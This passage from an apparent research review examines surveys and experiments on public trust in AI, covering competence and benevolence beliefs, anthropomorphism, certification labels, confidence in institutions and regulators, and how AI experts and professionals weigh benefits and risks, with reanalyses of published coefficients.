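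The survey measured people's general tendency to trust automated technology, which it divided into four parts. Three are beliefs that such systems are competent, are benevolent and have integrity. The fourth, trusting stance, is a readiness to trust automated technology before knowing much about it. The researchers used these four parts to predict perceived benefits, perceived risks and acceptance. Acceptance is the average of people's ratings of 11 applications, from robot vacuum cleaners to self-driving cars. The survey did not measure trust in AI as a separate outcome.

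Ding and colleagues report a coefficient of .13 from competence to perceived benefits and one of −.20 from benevolence to perceived risks. They label these β, the usual symbol for a standardised coefficient, but they are in points on the seven-point scales. The table shows them in standard deviations so they can be compared with coefficients from other studies.

| Part of the propensity to trust | Perceived benefits | Perceived risks | Acceptance (total effect) |
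|---|---|---|---|
| Competence | .17 | .02 (not significant) | .11 |
| Integrity | .19 | −.02 (not significant) | .12 |
| Benevolence | .04 | −.27 | .03 |
| Trusting stance | .03 | .09 | .05 |

People who believe AI is competent expect more benefits from it and accept it more, but they see no less risk. The pattern is almost the same for belief in its integrity. Belief in its benevolence, by contrast, has a large effect on perceived risk and very little on perceived benefit. This makes sense given the risks in the questionnaire, which included lost jobs, privacy violations and biased algorithms. A more competent system can replace more workers and infer more from their data, so people have reason to worry less about these risks if they believe AI works in people's interest, but not if they only believe it is good at its job.

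Integrity and competence beliefs correlate at .55, while benevolence correlates with them at only .21 and .24. Perhaps people take a machine's "integrity" to mean that it does what it is supposed to do every time. McKnight and colleagues deliberately replaced integrity with reliability in their model of trust in technology. If respondents read integrity as reliability too, the survey compared two versions of competence with one version of good intentions, and it can't show how much honesty matters.

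All four effects on acceptance are small. Perceived benefits (.29) and people's ratings of their own AI literacy (.26) have much larger coefficients. One reason is that the survey used a single statement for each of competence, benevolence and integrity, and error in a single answer tends to shrink its coefficient. The researchers dropped a second competence statement, about being wary of automated technology, because it correlated with the first at only .13.

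Familiarity may be another reason. In the full sample, 88% said they had never heard of generative AI such as ChatGPT, and household robots were the only application that more than half had heard of. Many respondents were judging the competence of things they knew almost nothing about. A user who has seen a chatbot write a hundred good emails and three bad ones has a much better basis for judging its competence, and that judgment might count for more in their decisions.

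### Vigilant trust

People with a stronger trusting stance expected slightly more benefits from AI but also saw more risks. Ding and colleagues call this vigilant trust, meaning openness to AI combined with continued scrutiny of it. They base the idea on epistemic vigilance, a theory from cognitive psychology that people stay open to new information while constantly checking how reliable the source is. Someone who is open to AI pays attention to more information about it, and so learns about more of its advantages and dangers.

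The evidence for this idea is weak, though it is plausible and would explain how a person can use AI every day and also worry about it. The survey did not measure scrutiny, and the researchers acknowledge that they inferred it from the coefficients. The raw correlation between trusting stance and perceived risk is only .04, and the coefficient is .09 when the equation includes benevolence, which correlates with trusting stance. An effect this small could also come from some respondents' mild tendency to agree with whatever the interviewer reads out, since agreeing raises the scores for trusting stance, benefits and risks.

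AI literacy shows the same pattern more clearly, with a coefficient of .38 for perceived benefits and .17 for perceived risks. People who know more about AI, or think they do, see more benefits and more risks. This finding supports the part of the argument about information, but it concerns knowledge rather than trust.

In the survey's other odd result, people who saw more risk were slightly more willing to accept AI (.05). Ding and colleagues offer three explanations: people who engage with AI notice its risks, large expected benefits outweigh the risks, or people in a country that is adopting AI quickly regard the risks as normal. A fourth possible explanation is that the researchers asked about the risks of AI in general but about acceptance of particular products. Someone who expects AI to destroy jobs has little reason to refuse a robot vacuum cleaner. When the researchers analysed products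 separately, higher perceived risk went with higher acceptance of the best-known product but had no significant relationship with acceptance of the least-known one.

This result also explains why benevolence has so little effect on acceptance in the model. People who believe that AI is benevolent expect slightly more benefits, which raises their acceptance. They also see fewer risks, which in this sample lowers acceptance by about the same amount. In a survey where perceived risk reduced acceptance, as it did among Americans asked about AI in radiology, believing that AI is benevolent would raise acceptance more.

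Intentions may also matter more for an AI that has power over the person, such as one that decides their working hours, than for a robot vacuum cleaner. Li and Bitterly (2024), cited by Ding and colleagues, found that a perceived lack of benevolence harms trust in AI that manages employees.

### Does it help if AI seems warm or human?

Psychologists often describe people's impressions of each other in terms of warmth and competence. Warmth covers friendliness, kindness and good intentions, so it is close to benevolence. *From tools to thieves* (Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues, 2025) measured both indirectly. Between May 2023 and August 2024, the researchers asked over 12,000 Americans to complete the sentence "AI is like…". A language model turned each answer into a point in a space where texts with similar meanings are close together. The researchers then calculated how near each answer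 was to words that people associate with warmth or coldness, and with competence or incompetence.

Warmth and competence both predicted trust, with coefficients of similar size. They were the strongest predictors of both trust and willingness to adopt AI, after how often a person used it. Adding warmth, competence and anthropomorphism to the regression modestly raised the variance explained in trust, from about 15% to 21%. The method does have an advantage over a questionnaire, where a respondent who ticks "agree" for both "AI is capable" and "I trust AI" may be answering almost the same question twice. That overlap is less likely when one of the answers is a phrase such as "a wise old friend".

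The scores are noisy, though. The method rated "Shoddy thief" as warm and "Like an imaginary friend" as cold. Cheng and colleagues also define warmth to include being trustworthy, which gives it an advantage in predicting trust.

During the study, the average warmth that Americans' answers attributed to AI rose by 41%, while the average competence fell by 8%. A single general attitude toward AI would not easily produce changes in opposite directions.

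People can see AI as human-like without seeing it as warm, as when they compare it to a thief. In Cheng and colleagues' data, anthropomorphism predicted trust less strongly than warmth or competence did. The meta-analyses seem to conflict on anthropomorphism. Yu reports a correlation of +.32 with trust, while Li and colleagues find that people are 0.38 standard deviations less accepting of AI that looks or talks like a human.

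An experiment suggests how both could be right. Reani, He and Bao (2026), in *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception*, had 1,256 people ask a chatbot how to invest their savings. Each person was randomly assigned a chatbot with a human photo or a picture of a computer, the name David or a code, and a friendly or machine-like writing style. Afterwards, participants rated how human-like the chatbot seemed, their cognitive trust (confidence in its competence and credibility) and their affective trust (a feeling that it is warm and means well).

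People who found the chatbot more human-like trusted it more, with correlations of .39 for cognitive trust and .59 for affective trust. But its photo, name and writing style had no significant effect on either kind of trust. The correlations may arise because users who already trust a chatbot tend to see it as human, or because some people rate both highly. Yu defines anthropomorphism as a perception and so would pick up this correlation. Li and colleagues coded whether the system actually imitated a human, which people might dislike, for example because they find it creepy.

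The experiment doesn't rule out a small effect. The friendly style, the most effective of the three features, made the chatbot seem more human-like by only 0.18 standard deviations. If the whole correlation between human-likeness and affective trust were causal, affective trust would have risen by about 0.10 standard deviations (0.18 × .59). A study with 1,256 people would miss an effect that small about half the time. But the experiment does make it unlikely that a photo and a first name increase trust much.

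The two kinds of trust also relate differently to perceived risk. People with one standard deviation more cognitive trust saw about 0.20 standard deviations less risk in following the chatbot's advice, other things being equal. Affective trust had no clear relationship with risk. In the Chinese survey, by contrast, benevolence went with lower perceived risk and competence did not. This is probably because the two studies asked about different dangers. Losing money on a bad recommendation depends mostly on the adviser's skill, unless the adviser earns a commission, while losing a job or privacy to AI depends more on the intentions of the people behind it.

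### What happens when a system makes mistakes

The comparisons between AI and humans in the two meta-analyses are weaker evidence about cause than they appear. The studies randomly assigned participants to an AI or a person, but mostly did not randomize how capable the AI was. Capability varied from study to study, along with the task. Experiments that vary the accuracy of a single system avoid this problem.

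The older studies concern automation. In the experiments that Lee and See describe, operators' trust in a controller fell after a lasting fault, and drivers trusted a navigation aid less when it made errors. Only the system's performance had changed, so these results show that competence affects trust. They can't be used to compare competence with intentions, because nobody had given the operators a reason to doubt the controller's motives.

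Dietvorst and colleagues (2015), in a study that Qin and colleagues collected, found that people "erroneously avoid algorithms after seeing them err". A strong reaction to a mistake is not in itself an error. Suppose Maria thinks her medical app is equally likely to be excellent (right 95% of the time) or mediocre (right 75% of the time). Before using it, she should expect it to be right 85% of the time.

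- If its first diagnosis is wrong, the chance that it is the excellent one falls from 50% to .05 / (.05 + .25) = 17%, and the accuracy she should expect falls to 78%.
- If its first diagnosis is right, the chance rises to .95 / (.95 + .75) = 56%, and the accuracy she should expect rises to 86%.

One mistake should therefore lower her estimate by about seven points, while one success should raise it by about one, so it can be reasonable for trust to build slowly and fall quickly.

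It is a mistake to turn from an algorithm to a human who does worse. According to one explanation from this research, summarised by Li and colleagues, people believe that algorithms make systematic mistakes and humans make random ones, and falsely imagine that human judgement could be nearly perfect. On this view, an algorithm's mistake seems to reveal a permanent flaw while a doctor's seems like a one-off, so people lose more trust in the algorithm for the same mistake.

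People also judge competence by signs that may have nothing to do with it. Efendić and colleagues (2020), another study in Qin and colleagues' collection, found that slow responses reduce trust in predictions by algorithms but not in predictions by humans. People may take a slow answer as a sign of careful thought in a person but of difficulty in a computer. An experiment that changes a system's real accuracy may therefore fail to change its *perceived* competence, and vice versa.

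### Is competence a cause of trust or part of it?

The studies disagree, though not always explicitly, about whether perceived competence predicts trust or is part of it. Cheng and colleagues use competence to predict trust, as Mayer and colleagues' model would suggest. Ding and colleagues treat competence as one of the four parts of a propensity to trust, and Reani and colleagues treat confidence in a system's competence as a kind of trust in itself. If competence is part of trust, the two are linked at least partly by definition, much as a student's maths mark is linked to their average mark.

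Razin and Feigh try to settle the question with data. They combine regression results from established trust questionnaires, and only then ask which factors make up trust and which precede or merely accompany it. They believe researchers are converging on a common structure, but they also note that some questionnaires measure trust based on performance, others measure trust based on the relationship, and a growing number mix the two. These differences affect any comparison of competence with good intentions, because competence will almost inevitably look more important in a study that uses the first type, and warmth in a study that uses the second.

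If trust is a willingness to be vulnerable, perceived competence has to be a cause of trust rather than part of it, because people can believe in a system's skill without being willing to depend on it. Maria might believe a trial showing that her app is accurate and still not take the tablets, because the company earns a commission. An experiment could test whether perceived competence produces trust only when people also believe in the company's good intentions, by varying both what patients know about the trial and what they know about the commission.

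## How much does trust in AI depend on confidence in the institutions behind it?

Confidence in institutions predicts trust in AI more strongly than any other factor in the 47-country survey, with a coefficient of .62. This coefficient probably overstates how much trust would rise if laws or companies improved, because people who already trust AI also tend to think the existing rules are good enough. Experiments with certification labels are a better test of cause and effect, and their results are mixed.

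### Why people judge the maker and the regulator

Maria can't test her medical app on a thousand patients or find out where her data goes. She can more easily form an opinion of the company that sells it, or of the authority that is supposed to check such apps. Other people, such as a job applicant whose CV a program has rejected, don't even know they are dealing with AI.

*The Sanction of Authority* (2021) argues that research on trusted AI had focused on people who knowingly use a particular system and neglected the wider public. It attributes public distrust to underdeveloped regulation, which can't yet guarantee that the AI systems around people deserve trust. To address this, it proposes rules for AI, resources to enforce them, and documentation that outsiders can audit.

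The argument can hold even if people don't know what the rules say. Most diners, for example, assume that somebody inspects the kitchen, though few have read a food hygiene code.

People also have more confidence in some institutions than in others. Gillespie and colleagues found that 85% of people in advanced economies have at least moderate confidence in universities to develop and use AI in the public's best interests, compared with 78% for health care institutions, 64% for big technology companies, 60% for other commercial organisations and 58% for the national government. The high confidence in health care institutions fits the researchers' view that trust in health care AI is higher partly because people trust medical professionals.

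### What can a coefficient of .62 mean?

In the institutional pathway, the perceived adequacy of laws and safeguards correlates with trust at .67, confidence in organisations correlates with trust at .54, and the two correlate with each other at .51. The standardised regression weights calculated from these correlations are .53 for perceived adequacy and .27 for confidence in organisations. Together they account for half of the variance in trust, before benefits, risks or knowledge are added to the model.

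Most respondents (83%) were not aware of any law, regulation or government policy on AI in their country, yet 43% considered the current rules sufficient. At least a quarter of respondents therefore considered the rules sufficient without being aware of any, which casts doubt on the interpretation that safeguards reassure people.

People's ratings of AI rules also don't closely follow the law. In Finland, Sweden, Ireland, France and Germany, a third or fewer consider the rules adequate, although the European Union's comprehensive AI Act covers all five countries. This may be partly because most of the Act's provisions did not yet apply at the time of the survey. In India, 73% consider the rules adequate, but only 48% think AI needs regulation at all.

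The Indian figures suggest that trust in AI may affect people's confidence in the rules, rather than the reverse. Someone who thinks AI is mostly harmless will be satisfied with weak rules, while someone who thinks it is dangerous may find even strict ones inadequate. Differences between income groups fit this explanation too. People with high incomes trust AI more, and 69% of them consider the rules sufficient, compared with 28% of people with low incomes. They are also less likely to think regulation is necessary (54%, compared with well over 70%). Both groups live in the same country under the same laws, so the laws themselves can't explain why their ratings differ so much.

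Some of the overlap comes from the wording, as in the statement about safeguards that make people feel comfortable with AI. Belief that the rules are adequate correlates less with how much people use AI (.45) than with how much they trust it (.67) or accept it (.64). We would expect this if the correlations with trust and acceptance came partly from asking people for similar opinions twice, but use also depends on other things, such as whether someone's job requires it.

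A general tendency to trust could also raise all these answers together. Gu and Zhang found that propensity to trust strongly predicted trust in medical AI, but the 47-country model doesn't include it. If propensity correlated at .60 with both trust in AI and the perceived adequacy of the rules, it would produce a correlation of .36 between them (.60 × .60), more than half of the actual .67, even if neither affected the other. The differences in confidence between universities and governments don't rule this out, because a trusting person and a suspicious one can both rank universities first and still differ in how much they trust every institution on the list.

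Each of these explanations probably accounts for part of the .62, but a single survey can't show how much each contributes. Changes over time reveal only a little more. Average ratings of current laws held steady while trust fell, so views of the law can't explain the fall. They may still affect how much people trust AI at any one time.

### Government, industry and support for regulation in the US

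*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) separates the regulator from the companies it regulates. The online survey covered 1,099 American adults, recruited between May and July 2023 to match the census. It measured support for regulation rather than trust or acceptance, asking about slowing down AI development and banning some advanced AI, such as AI that is smarter than humans. Average support was 4.8 out of 7 for a slowdown and 4.7 for bans.

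The scale for trust in AI covered trust in chatbots, large language models, robots and game-playing AI. The industry scale measured trust in companies and beliefs about whether developers put safety before profit and can control what they build. The government scale had one question about trust and two about whether governments have the power to regulate AI. Perceived risk covered human extinction and harm to the respondent, to people in the US and to future generations.

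| Predictor | Correlation with support for a slowdown | Coefficient for slowdown, without risk | Coefficient for slowdown, with risk | Coefficient for bans, without risk | Coefficient for bans, with risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in government | −.05 | .23 | .16 | .20 | .12 |
| Trust in industry | −.41 | −.27 | −.14 | −.11 | .05 (not significant) |
| Trust in AI | −.46 | −.37 | −.18 | −.39 | −.16 |
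| Perceived risk | .60 | – | .49 | – | .59 |

People who trust the AI industry or AI itself tend to be less supportive of an AI slowdown. Bullock and colleagues suggest that people who trust the companies see less need for the government to intervene. Adding perceived risk to the model raises the explained variance in support from 28% to 46% for a slowdown and from 20% to 46% for bans, so perceived risk predicts support for regulation better than any kind of trust does.

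The simple correlation between trust in government and support for regulation is about zero, and for the single question that mentions trust in governments it is negative (−.28). Americans who trust the government more also tend to trust AI companies and AI itself, and such people see less need for a slowdown. Bullock and colleagues conclude that people who trust the government favour regulation, but the coefficients are positive only when comparing people who trust companies and AI equally. Among them, those who trust the government more are somewhat keener on regulation, perhaps because they expect it to work.

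When perceived risk enters the equation, the coefficient for trust in AI on support for a slowdown falls from −.37 to −.18. The arithmetic behind the fall is

−.37 ≈ −.18 + (.49 × −.39)

The −.39 means that people with one standard deviation more trust in AI see about 0.39 standard deviations less risk, holding the other predictors constant. So about half the relationship between trust and opposition to a slowdown overlaps with perceived risk. That half is an indirect effect if trust makes people less afraid, but confounding if fear of AI makes people both distrust it and want to slow it down. Bullock and colleagues note that they couldn't test causal relationships with these data.

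The remaining −.18 isn't necessarily a direct effect of trust either. The risk scale has no questions about jobs, privacy or misinformation, so people with the same risk score may still differ in how much they worry about these issues.

The survey also helps interpret the institutional coefficient in the 47-country model. Trust in AI correlates at .67 with trust in industry and at .62 with the single question about trusting governments. Together, the two predictors account for half the variance in trust in AI, as the two institutional beliefs did in the larger survey.

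If we replace the single question with the full government scale, which is mostly about regulatory power, the correlation with trust in AI is only .39, and the weight alongside trust in industry is about .07. The scale is not very reliable (alpha = .64), which lowers both numbers. Still, the belief that the government *could* regulate AI seems to have little to do with trusting AI. This fits the view that people who trust one party tend to trust others, but it doesn't refute the view that safeguards reassure people, because a government can have powers it doesn't use.

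### Do people rely on authorities when they know little?

If people judge institutions because they can't judge the technology, confidence in institutions should matter most to those who know little about the technology. In a well-known study from 2000, Siegrist and Cvetkovich asked 90 students to rate 25 hazards. They reported that trust in the authorities was associated with lower perceived risk and higher perceived benefit only for hazards that people felt they knew little about. If the same holds for AI, confidence in institutions should matter less as people learn more about the technology.

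*Is the Effect of Trust on Risk Perceptions a Matter of Knowledge* (Pauer, Rutjens and colleagues, 2024) reports a 2022 repeat of the study with 1,070 people and 33 hazards. The participants were students in Germany and the Netherlands and online workers in the US. They rated each hazard's risks and benefits to their country, their own knowledge of it, and their confidence in the authorities regulating it.

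The preregistered test contradicted the original claim. Among people who felt they knew little about a hazard, one standard deviation more trust in the authorities was associated with 0.15 standard deviations less perceived risk. Among people who felt they knew a lot, the figure was 0.18. This difference is statistically significant but tiny, and the study had 35,310 ratings with which to detect it. For perceived benefits, the coefficients were 0.16 and 0.17, which did not differ significantly. Trust in the authorities therefore mattered about equally however much people felt they knew.

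Pauer and colleagues suggest that the original result may have been a false positive from a small sample, or that the internet has since made people less dependent on authorities for information. The second explanation would account for a weaker link between trust and perceived risk among people who know little, but it less easily explains an equally strong link among people who feel well informed.

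They then looked for other explanations in analyses they had not preregistered. Trust in the authorities was slightly more closely related to perceived risk among people who felt they lacked personal control over a hazard (−.13) than among those who felt they had more (−.10). The gap was wider for hazards people often encountered (−.27 versus −.20) and disappeared for those they rarely encountered. This may be because people who can't protect themselves depend on someone else to do it. But the differences are small, and the researchers treat the finding as exploratory.

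AI was not among the 33 hazards. The closest was probably social media, which participants encountered more often than any other hazard and felt they knew a great deal about (5.7 out of 7). Their confidence in the authorities regulating it was 2.8 out of 7, lower than for any other hazard except climate change and lobbying. If people come to see AI in the same way, familiarity alone won't give them confidence in its regulators.

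The idea about control also leads to a prediction about AI. People can close a chatbot they dislike, but employees can't opt out of an AI system that sets their schedules every week, so confidence in the employer and the law should matter more to the employees. Gillespie and colleagues' model can't test this because it estimates a single institutional coefficient for all respondents.

### Do certificates and audits raise trust?

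People say that safeguards would make them trust AI more. In the 47-country survey, 86% said they would be more willing to trust an AI system if they could opt out of having their data used, 84% if its accuracy and reliability were monitored, and 74% if an independent third party had vouched for it. In the 17 countries surveyed twice, average agreement with such statements rose from 72% in 2022 to 80% in 2024.

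These answers are weak evidence of what would happen if the safeguards were introduced. It would be odd to say that monitoring a system's accuracy makes one less willing to trust it, and people can agree that it makes them more willing even if the change is slight. The question also asks people to suppose the safeguard exists, whereas in practice they see a logo or a sentence on a website and have to decide whether to believe it.

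Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues (2024), in *In seal we trust?*, ran a preregistered online study of trust seals for AI systems and found that the seals generally had no effect on trust, though trust did rise among participants who trusted the institution that issued the seal. Participants most wanted seals showing that someone had verified the system, but they understood these seals least.

The finding about issuers suggests that a seal passes on trust that people already have in an institution. A seal would then be most useful to a small, unknown company, provided the issuer is well known and respected. But people who trust the issuer may differ from other participants in many ways, so a firmer test would randomly attribute the same seal to either a respected issuer or an obscure one.

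Other studies are more favourable to labels. Scharowski et al. (2023), in *Certification labels for trustworthy AI*, combined 12 interviews with a survey of 302 people and concluded that labels can communicate trustworthiness effectively. In the interviews, labels eased worries, particularly about privacy and data protection.

de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Black Boxes*, found positive effects in three experiments. A simple certification label increased both cognitive and affective trust in an AI system, as well as the intention to use it. Labels that listed the principles behind the certificate worked better than plain ones. The effects held whether the stakes were high or low. Cognitive trust was the main link between the label and the intention to use the system, so the label may work mostly by making the system seem competent.

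The first of these experiments is modest evidence on its own. The researchers recruited participants through social media and direct messages, and removed 38 who agreed that they had never used a smartphone, a statement meant to catch people who weren't reading. The remaining 128 had an average age of 28 and mostly lived in Germany. The two later experiments also found an effect, which makes the result more convincing, but all three measured what people intended to do after reading about an AI system, not whether they later relied on one.

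One proposed explanation for the mixed results is a "trust tipping point", which *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025) describes as a threshold above which a label can't increase trust further. *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025) adds that labels also do little for the least trustworthy systems and work best for moderately trustworthy ones. A certificate might then add little trust in a scan reader that a famous hospital already uses, and it might not persuade people to trust an app from a company with a history of selling patients' data. The idea is reasonable, but researchers could use it to explain away almost any failed experiment unless they measure how trustworthy a system seems before they add the label.

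About three quarters of people say that independent assurance would increase their trust, but actual labels increase it in only some studies. A similar gap may exist in finance. *Formal verification for robo-advisors* cites a survey in which about 71% of investors who had used automated advisers called certification very important in choosing a financial adviser. It also cites experiments in which labels had no effect on trust.

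Labels can also shift trust from some systems to others without increasing it overall. De Almeida and colleagues found that people who had seen a labelled AI system trusted unlabelled systems less and were less willing to use them. This is useful if the unlabelled systems are worse, but if they are just as good and their makers can't afford certification, people will avoid them for no good reason.

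All these experiments tested labels, and a law might affect trust differently. It would cover every system of a certain kind, so there would be no unlabelled ones to seem less trustworthy by comparison, but users would also see nothing on the screen to remind them of it. Since so few people know of any AI law in their country, researchers could tell a random half of a sample what the law requires and then compare the two halves' trust. Learning what the law requires might even lower trust, because some people who now consider the rules adequate may be assuming protections that don't exist.

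## Do professionals and AI experts weigh benefits, risks and competence as the public does?

When judging AI overall, AI researchers weigh its benefits about as heavily as the German public does, but weigh its risks less heavily. In surveys of the public, trust in AI is more closely related to its benefits than to its risks, but this is not the case among health practitioners in the United Arab Emirates. Competence is harder to compare because most studies of these groups leave it out or count it as part of trust.

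AI experts and professionals who use AI know different things. An AI researcher understands how a scan-reading system works but may never have read a scan. A radiologist can tell whether the system has marked a real tumour but may not know how the system found it.

### What AI experts and the German public expect

In *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,100 members of the German public and 119 academic AI experts. Each person read a random 15 of 71 scenarios about what AI might do within ten years, such as diagnose illnesses, create many jobs or destroy humanity. They rated how likely each scenario was, how risky it was for them personally, how useful it would be, and whether it would be positive or negative. The researchers call this last rating "value", an overall evaluation that is different from both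 trust and acceptance.

| Average rating, from −100 to +100 | AI experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 25 | 13 |
| Risk | 19 | 35 |
| Benefit | 15 | −5 |
| Value | −4 | −20 |

Even the experts' average value is slightly negative, but a different list of scenarios could easily have made it positive. The differences between the two groups are more informative.

The study did not measure competence. The likelihood ratings come closest, because many of the scenarios describe something AI would have to be able to do. Experts who thought the scenarios more likely also tended to value them more (a correlation of .39), while among the public the two were almost unrelated (.04). But the scenarios include AI dividing society as well as AI improving people's health, and someone can expect AI to be powerful without expecting it to do its tasks well.

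### Recalculating the weights

Brauner and colleagues used perceived benefit and perceived risk to predict value. They report coefficients of .703 for benefit and −.361 for risk among the public, and .623 and −.195 among experts. They label these β, but the correlations in the same paper give different standardised coefficients. Using the formula for two predictors:

- Public, benefit: (.869 − .749 × .639) / (1 − .639²) = .66
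- Public, risk: (−.749 + .869 × .639) / (1 − .639²) = −.33
- Experts, benefit: (.712 − .418 × .295) / (1 − .295²) = .64
- Experts, risk: (−.418 + .712 × .295) / (1 − .295²) = −.23

With these coefficients, benefit and risk explain 82% of the variance in value among the public and 55% among experts, matching what the paper reports. With the printed coefficients, the figures would be 88% and 53%. The printed coefficients are probably unstandardised, so they show how many points value changes when benefit or risk rises by one point. Putting the public's average ratings into the printed equation gives an average value of −19.8, almost exactly the actual −19.7.

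The main findings still hold after the correction. Benefit weighs about the same in both groups, and risk weighs less among experts. In the printed coefficients, the difference in the weight of risk is about 2.5 times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The difference for benefit is about one standard error.

The researchers' own test doesn't quite establish that experts and the public weigh risk differently. It combined the two groups in one regression and included a variable for group membership, which was significant. This shows that the groups value AI slightly differently, by about four points, when they see the same risk and benefit. To test for a difference in how they weigh risk, the regression would need an interaction between group and risk.

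Experts view AI more favourably than the public mainly because they expect more good from it, not because they give risk less weight. On average, they expect 20.5 points more benefit and see 15.4 points less risk. Multiplying these differences by the experts' printed coefficients gives 12.8 points of value for benefit and 3.0 for risk, which together roughly match the actual gap of 15.7. Using the public's coefficients gives 14.4 and 5.6, so benefit still contributes more.

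### Do experts really discount risk?

Brauner and colleagues suggest that experts' familiarity with AI reduces the influence of risk on their judgement, while the public may focus on the downsides because of limited knowledge or negative portrayals of AI. That is plausible, but the correlations suggest that experts also judge benefit and risk more separately. Among the public, perceived benefit and risk correlate at −.64, so people who think AI is riskier tend to think it is less useful. Among experts, the correlation is only −.30.

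| Share of the differences in value | Public | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Explained only by benefit | 26% | 38% |
| Explained only by risk | 6% | 5% |
| Shared by benefit and risk | 50% | 13% |

If risk were the only predictor, it would explain 56% of the variance in value among the public and 17% among experts. Almost all of this difference is in the part that risk shares with benefit, and the part that only risk explains is nearly the same in both groups. Experts therefore seem to differ from the public more in how far they separate risk from benefit than in how much risk matters by itself. They are more likely than the public to consider AI both dangerous and useful.

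The difference in the weight of risk also shrinks if we compare scenarios instead of people. For this analysis, the researchers averaged the ratings of each scenario and examined why some were valued more than others. The printed coefficients for risk are −.48 among experts and −.50 among the public. The standardised coefficients, again calculated from the correlations, are −.38 and −.45. So when a scenario seems dangerous, experts lower their rating of its value nearly as much as the public does.

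The first analysis shows that how risky an expert finds AI in general doesn't help much in predicting their overall opinion of it, while the second shows that experts as a group still object to risky uses. "Experts discount risk" therefore fairly summarizes only the first result. Both results are imprecise for experts because each expert's averages depend on which 15 scenarios they rated, and only about 25 experts rated each scenario.

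### AI that advises and AI that decides

Some scenarios divide the two groups much more than others.

| Scenario | Risk: experts | Risk: public | Benefit: experts | Benefit: public | Value: experts | Value: public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI carries out medical diagnoses | 5 | 21 | 54 | 32 | 61 | 16 |
| AI decides on medical treatments | 13 | 46 | 55 | 6 | 39 | −15 |
| AI administers justice | 40 | 65 | 22 | −26 | −12 | −43 |
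| Criminals misuse AI | 78 | 68 | −62 | −27 | −92 | −66 |

Experts expect as much benefit from AI that chooses treatments as from AI that diagnoses. The public expects far less, and sees more than twice as much risk. A wrong diagnosis can also lead to the wrong treatment, but people may assume that a doctor will look at the diagnosis first. Experts are also less enthusiastic about AI that chooses treatments, though they still rate it positively.

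Experts view some possible effects of AI less favourably than the public does. They rate criminal misuse as more likely, riskier and worse, and they are also more negative about AI dividing society or favouring certain groups of people.

The same team analysed the public's answers separately in *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), comparing people as well as scenarios. Benefit was again the strongest predictor of value, and benefit and risk together explained over 96% of the differences between scenarios, according to Dolan's *A major new study charts the surprising ways people weigh AI’s risks* (2025). The perceived likelihood of a scenario added nothing significant. When asked for the most important aim in governing AI, 45% chose human control and oversight, which fits their dislike of AI that decides on treatments.

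Philipp Brauner told Dolan that highlighting tangible benefits may do more for acceptance than trying to reduce risks. The data don't establish this, because although they show that people like the scenarios they find useful, nobody tried to change participants' minds about how useful or safe a scenario was. The study also measured value rather than acceptance. And letting a doctor overrule an AI system that decides on treatments might well both reduce the risk and make the system more useful.

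### Who counts as an AI expert?

The 119 experts are a small convenience sample. Brauner and colleagues contacted about 450 AI researchers, partly through their own academic networks, and asked them to forward the invitation. Most participants worked in Germany, half had five years of experience or less, and eleven described their knowledge of AI as basic.

The experts were also younger than the public (median age 36.5, compared with 51) and more likely to be men (78%, compared with 48%). In the separate analysis of the public, older people saw more risk and less benefit, and women valued AI slightly less. Age and gender may therefore explain some of the gap between experts and the public. People who already like AI are also more likely to choose it as a career, so the gap doesn't show that learning about AI makes people like it.

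A Pew Research Center survey compared larger groups in the United States. Communications of the ACM reports that it covered 5,410 adults and 1,013 experts, whom the researchers found among authors and presenters at AI-related conferences in 2023 and 2024. The experts included people who work on the business, social and ethical sides of AI. The two groups gave similar answers about regulation, which is a different outcome from trust or value: 58% of the public and 56% of the experts worried that the US would not go far enough in regulating AI. Experts can still want rules for AI even if they give risk less weight in their overall opinion of it.

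### Benefits and risks for people who use AI at work

A nurse or teacher who considers using AI has to think about a particular job rather than the future of society. Alsalloum, Badr and colleagues (2026), in *Acceptance and Readiness for AI Among United Arab Emirates–Based Health Care Practitioners*, surveyed 182 practitioners in 2024, including 71 nurses and 33 doctors. Their structural equation model has these arrows:

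- Trust affects perceived benefit (.19), perceived risk (−.30) and "perception" (.70), which covers AI's expected impact on the profession and how prepared practitioners feel for it.
- Trust (.45), perception (.46), benefit (.17) and risk (−.14) affect acceptance.
- Acceptance affects readiness (.87), or how far practitioners feel they have the skills and understanding to use AI.

This model treats trust as a predictor of benefit and risk, unlike the four-pathway model of Gillespie and colleagues. Trust is the only predictor of each, so the coefficients are the same as correlations and would be equally strong in the other direction. Trust correlates at .19 with benefit and −.30 with risk, compared with .81 and −.54 among American adults asked about AI in radiology. With only 182 practitioners, the difference in strength between .19 and .30 could be due to chance, but a lead for benefit as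 large as the one among the American adults would probably have been detected.

One explanation is that the benefits of AI go largely to patients and hospitals, while practitioners fear they will be blamed when it fails. Another is that the benefit scale measured something unusual. The acceptance scale includes a question about usefulness, so benefit should correlate strongly with acceptance, but the correlation is only about .33. The American survey may also have exaggerated the link between benefit and trust, because it used questions about diagnostic accuracy to measure both.

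Another reason for caution is that the researchers recruited through their professional networks, and more than half of the participants worked in Dubai. The model also fits poorly by the usual cutoffs (RMSEA .091, CFI .906). The paper reports identical fit for the measurement model and the full model, although the full model is more restricted, so it is hard to tell how well the proposed relationships between the variables fit the data.

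*Preservice mathematics teachers’ AI adoption intentions* (Mosia, Nannim and colleagues, 2026) studied 130 South African students training to teach mathematics and their intention to use AI in their teaching, a form of acceptance. Trust had the largest coefficient (.38), followed by usefulness (.26), awareness of AI (.19) and perceived risk (−.16). Ease of use had no significant direct effect (.11). Usefulness had a stronger effect than risk, but the difference was smaller than the one between benefit and risk in most surveys of the public.

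This study also tested whether benefit and risk interact, which the models of public attitudes to AI discussed earlier did not. Each extra point of usefulness raised intention by .52 points among students who saw little risk, but by only .16 among those who saw a lot. Risk also mattered more to students who found AI useful. An extra point of risk lowered intention by about .34 points among students who rated usefulness one standard deviation above average, and by about .04 among those who rated it one standard deviation below. Europeans' views of genetically modified food followed the same pattern, with risk mattering most to people who saw a benefit.

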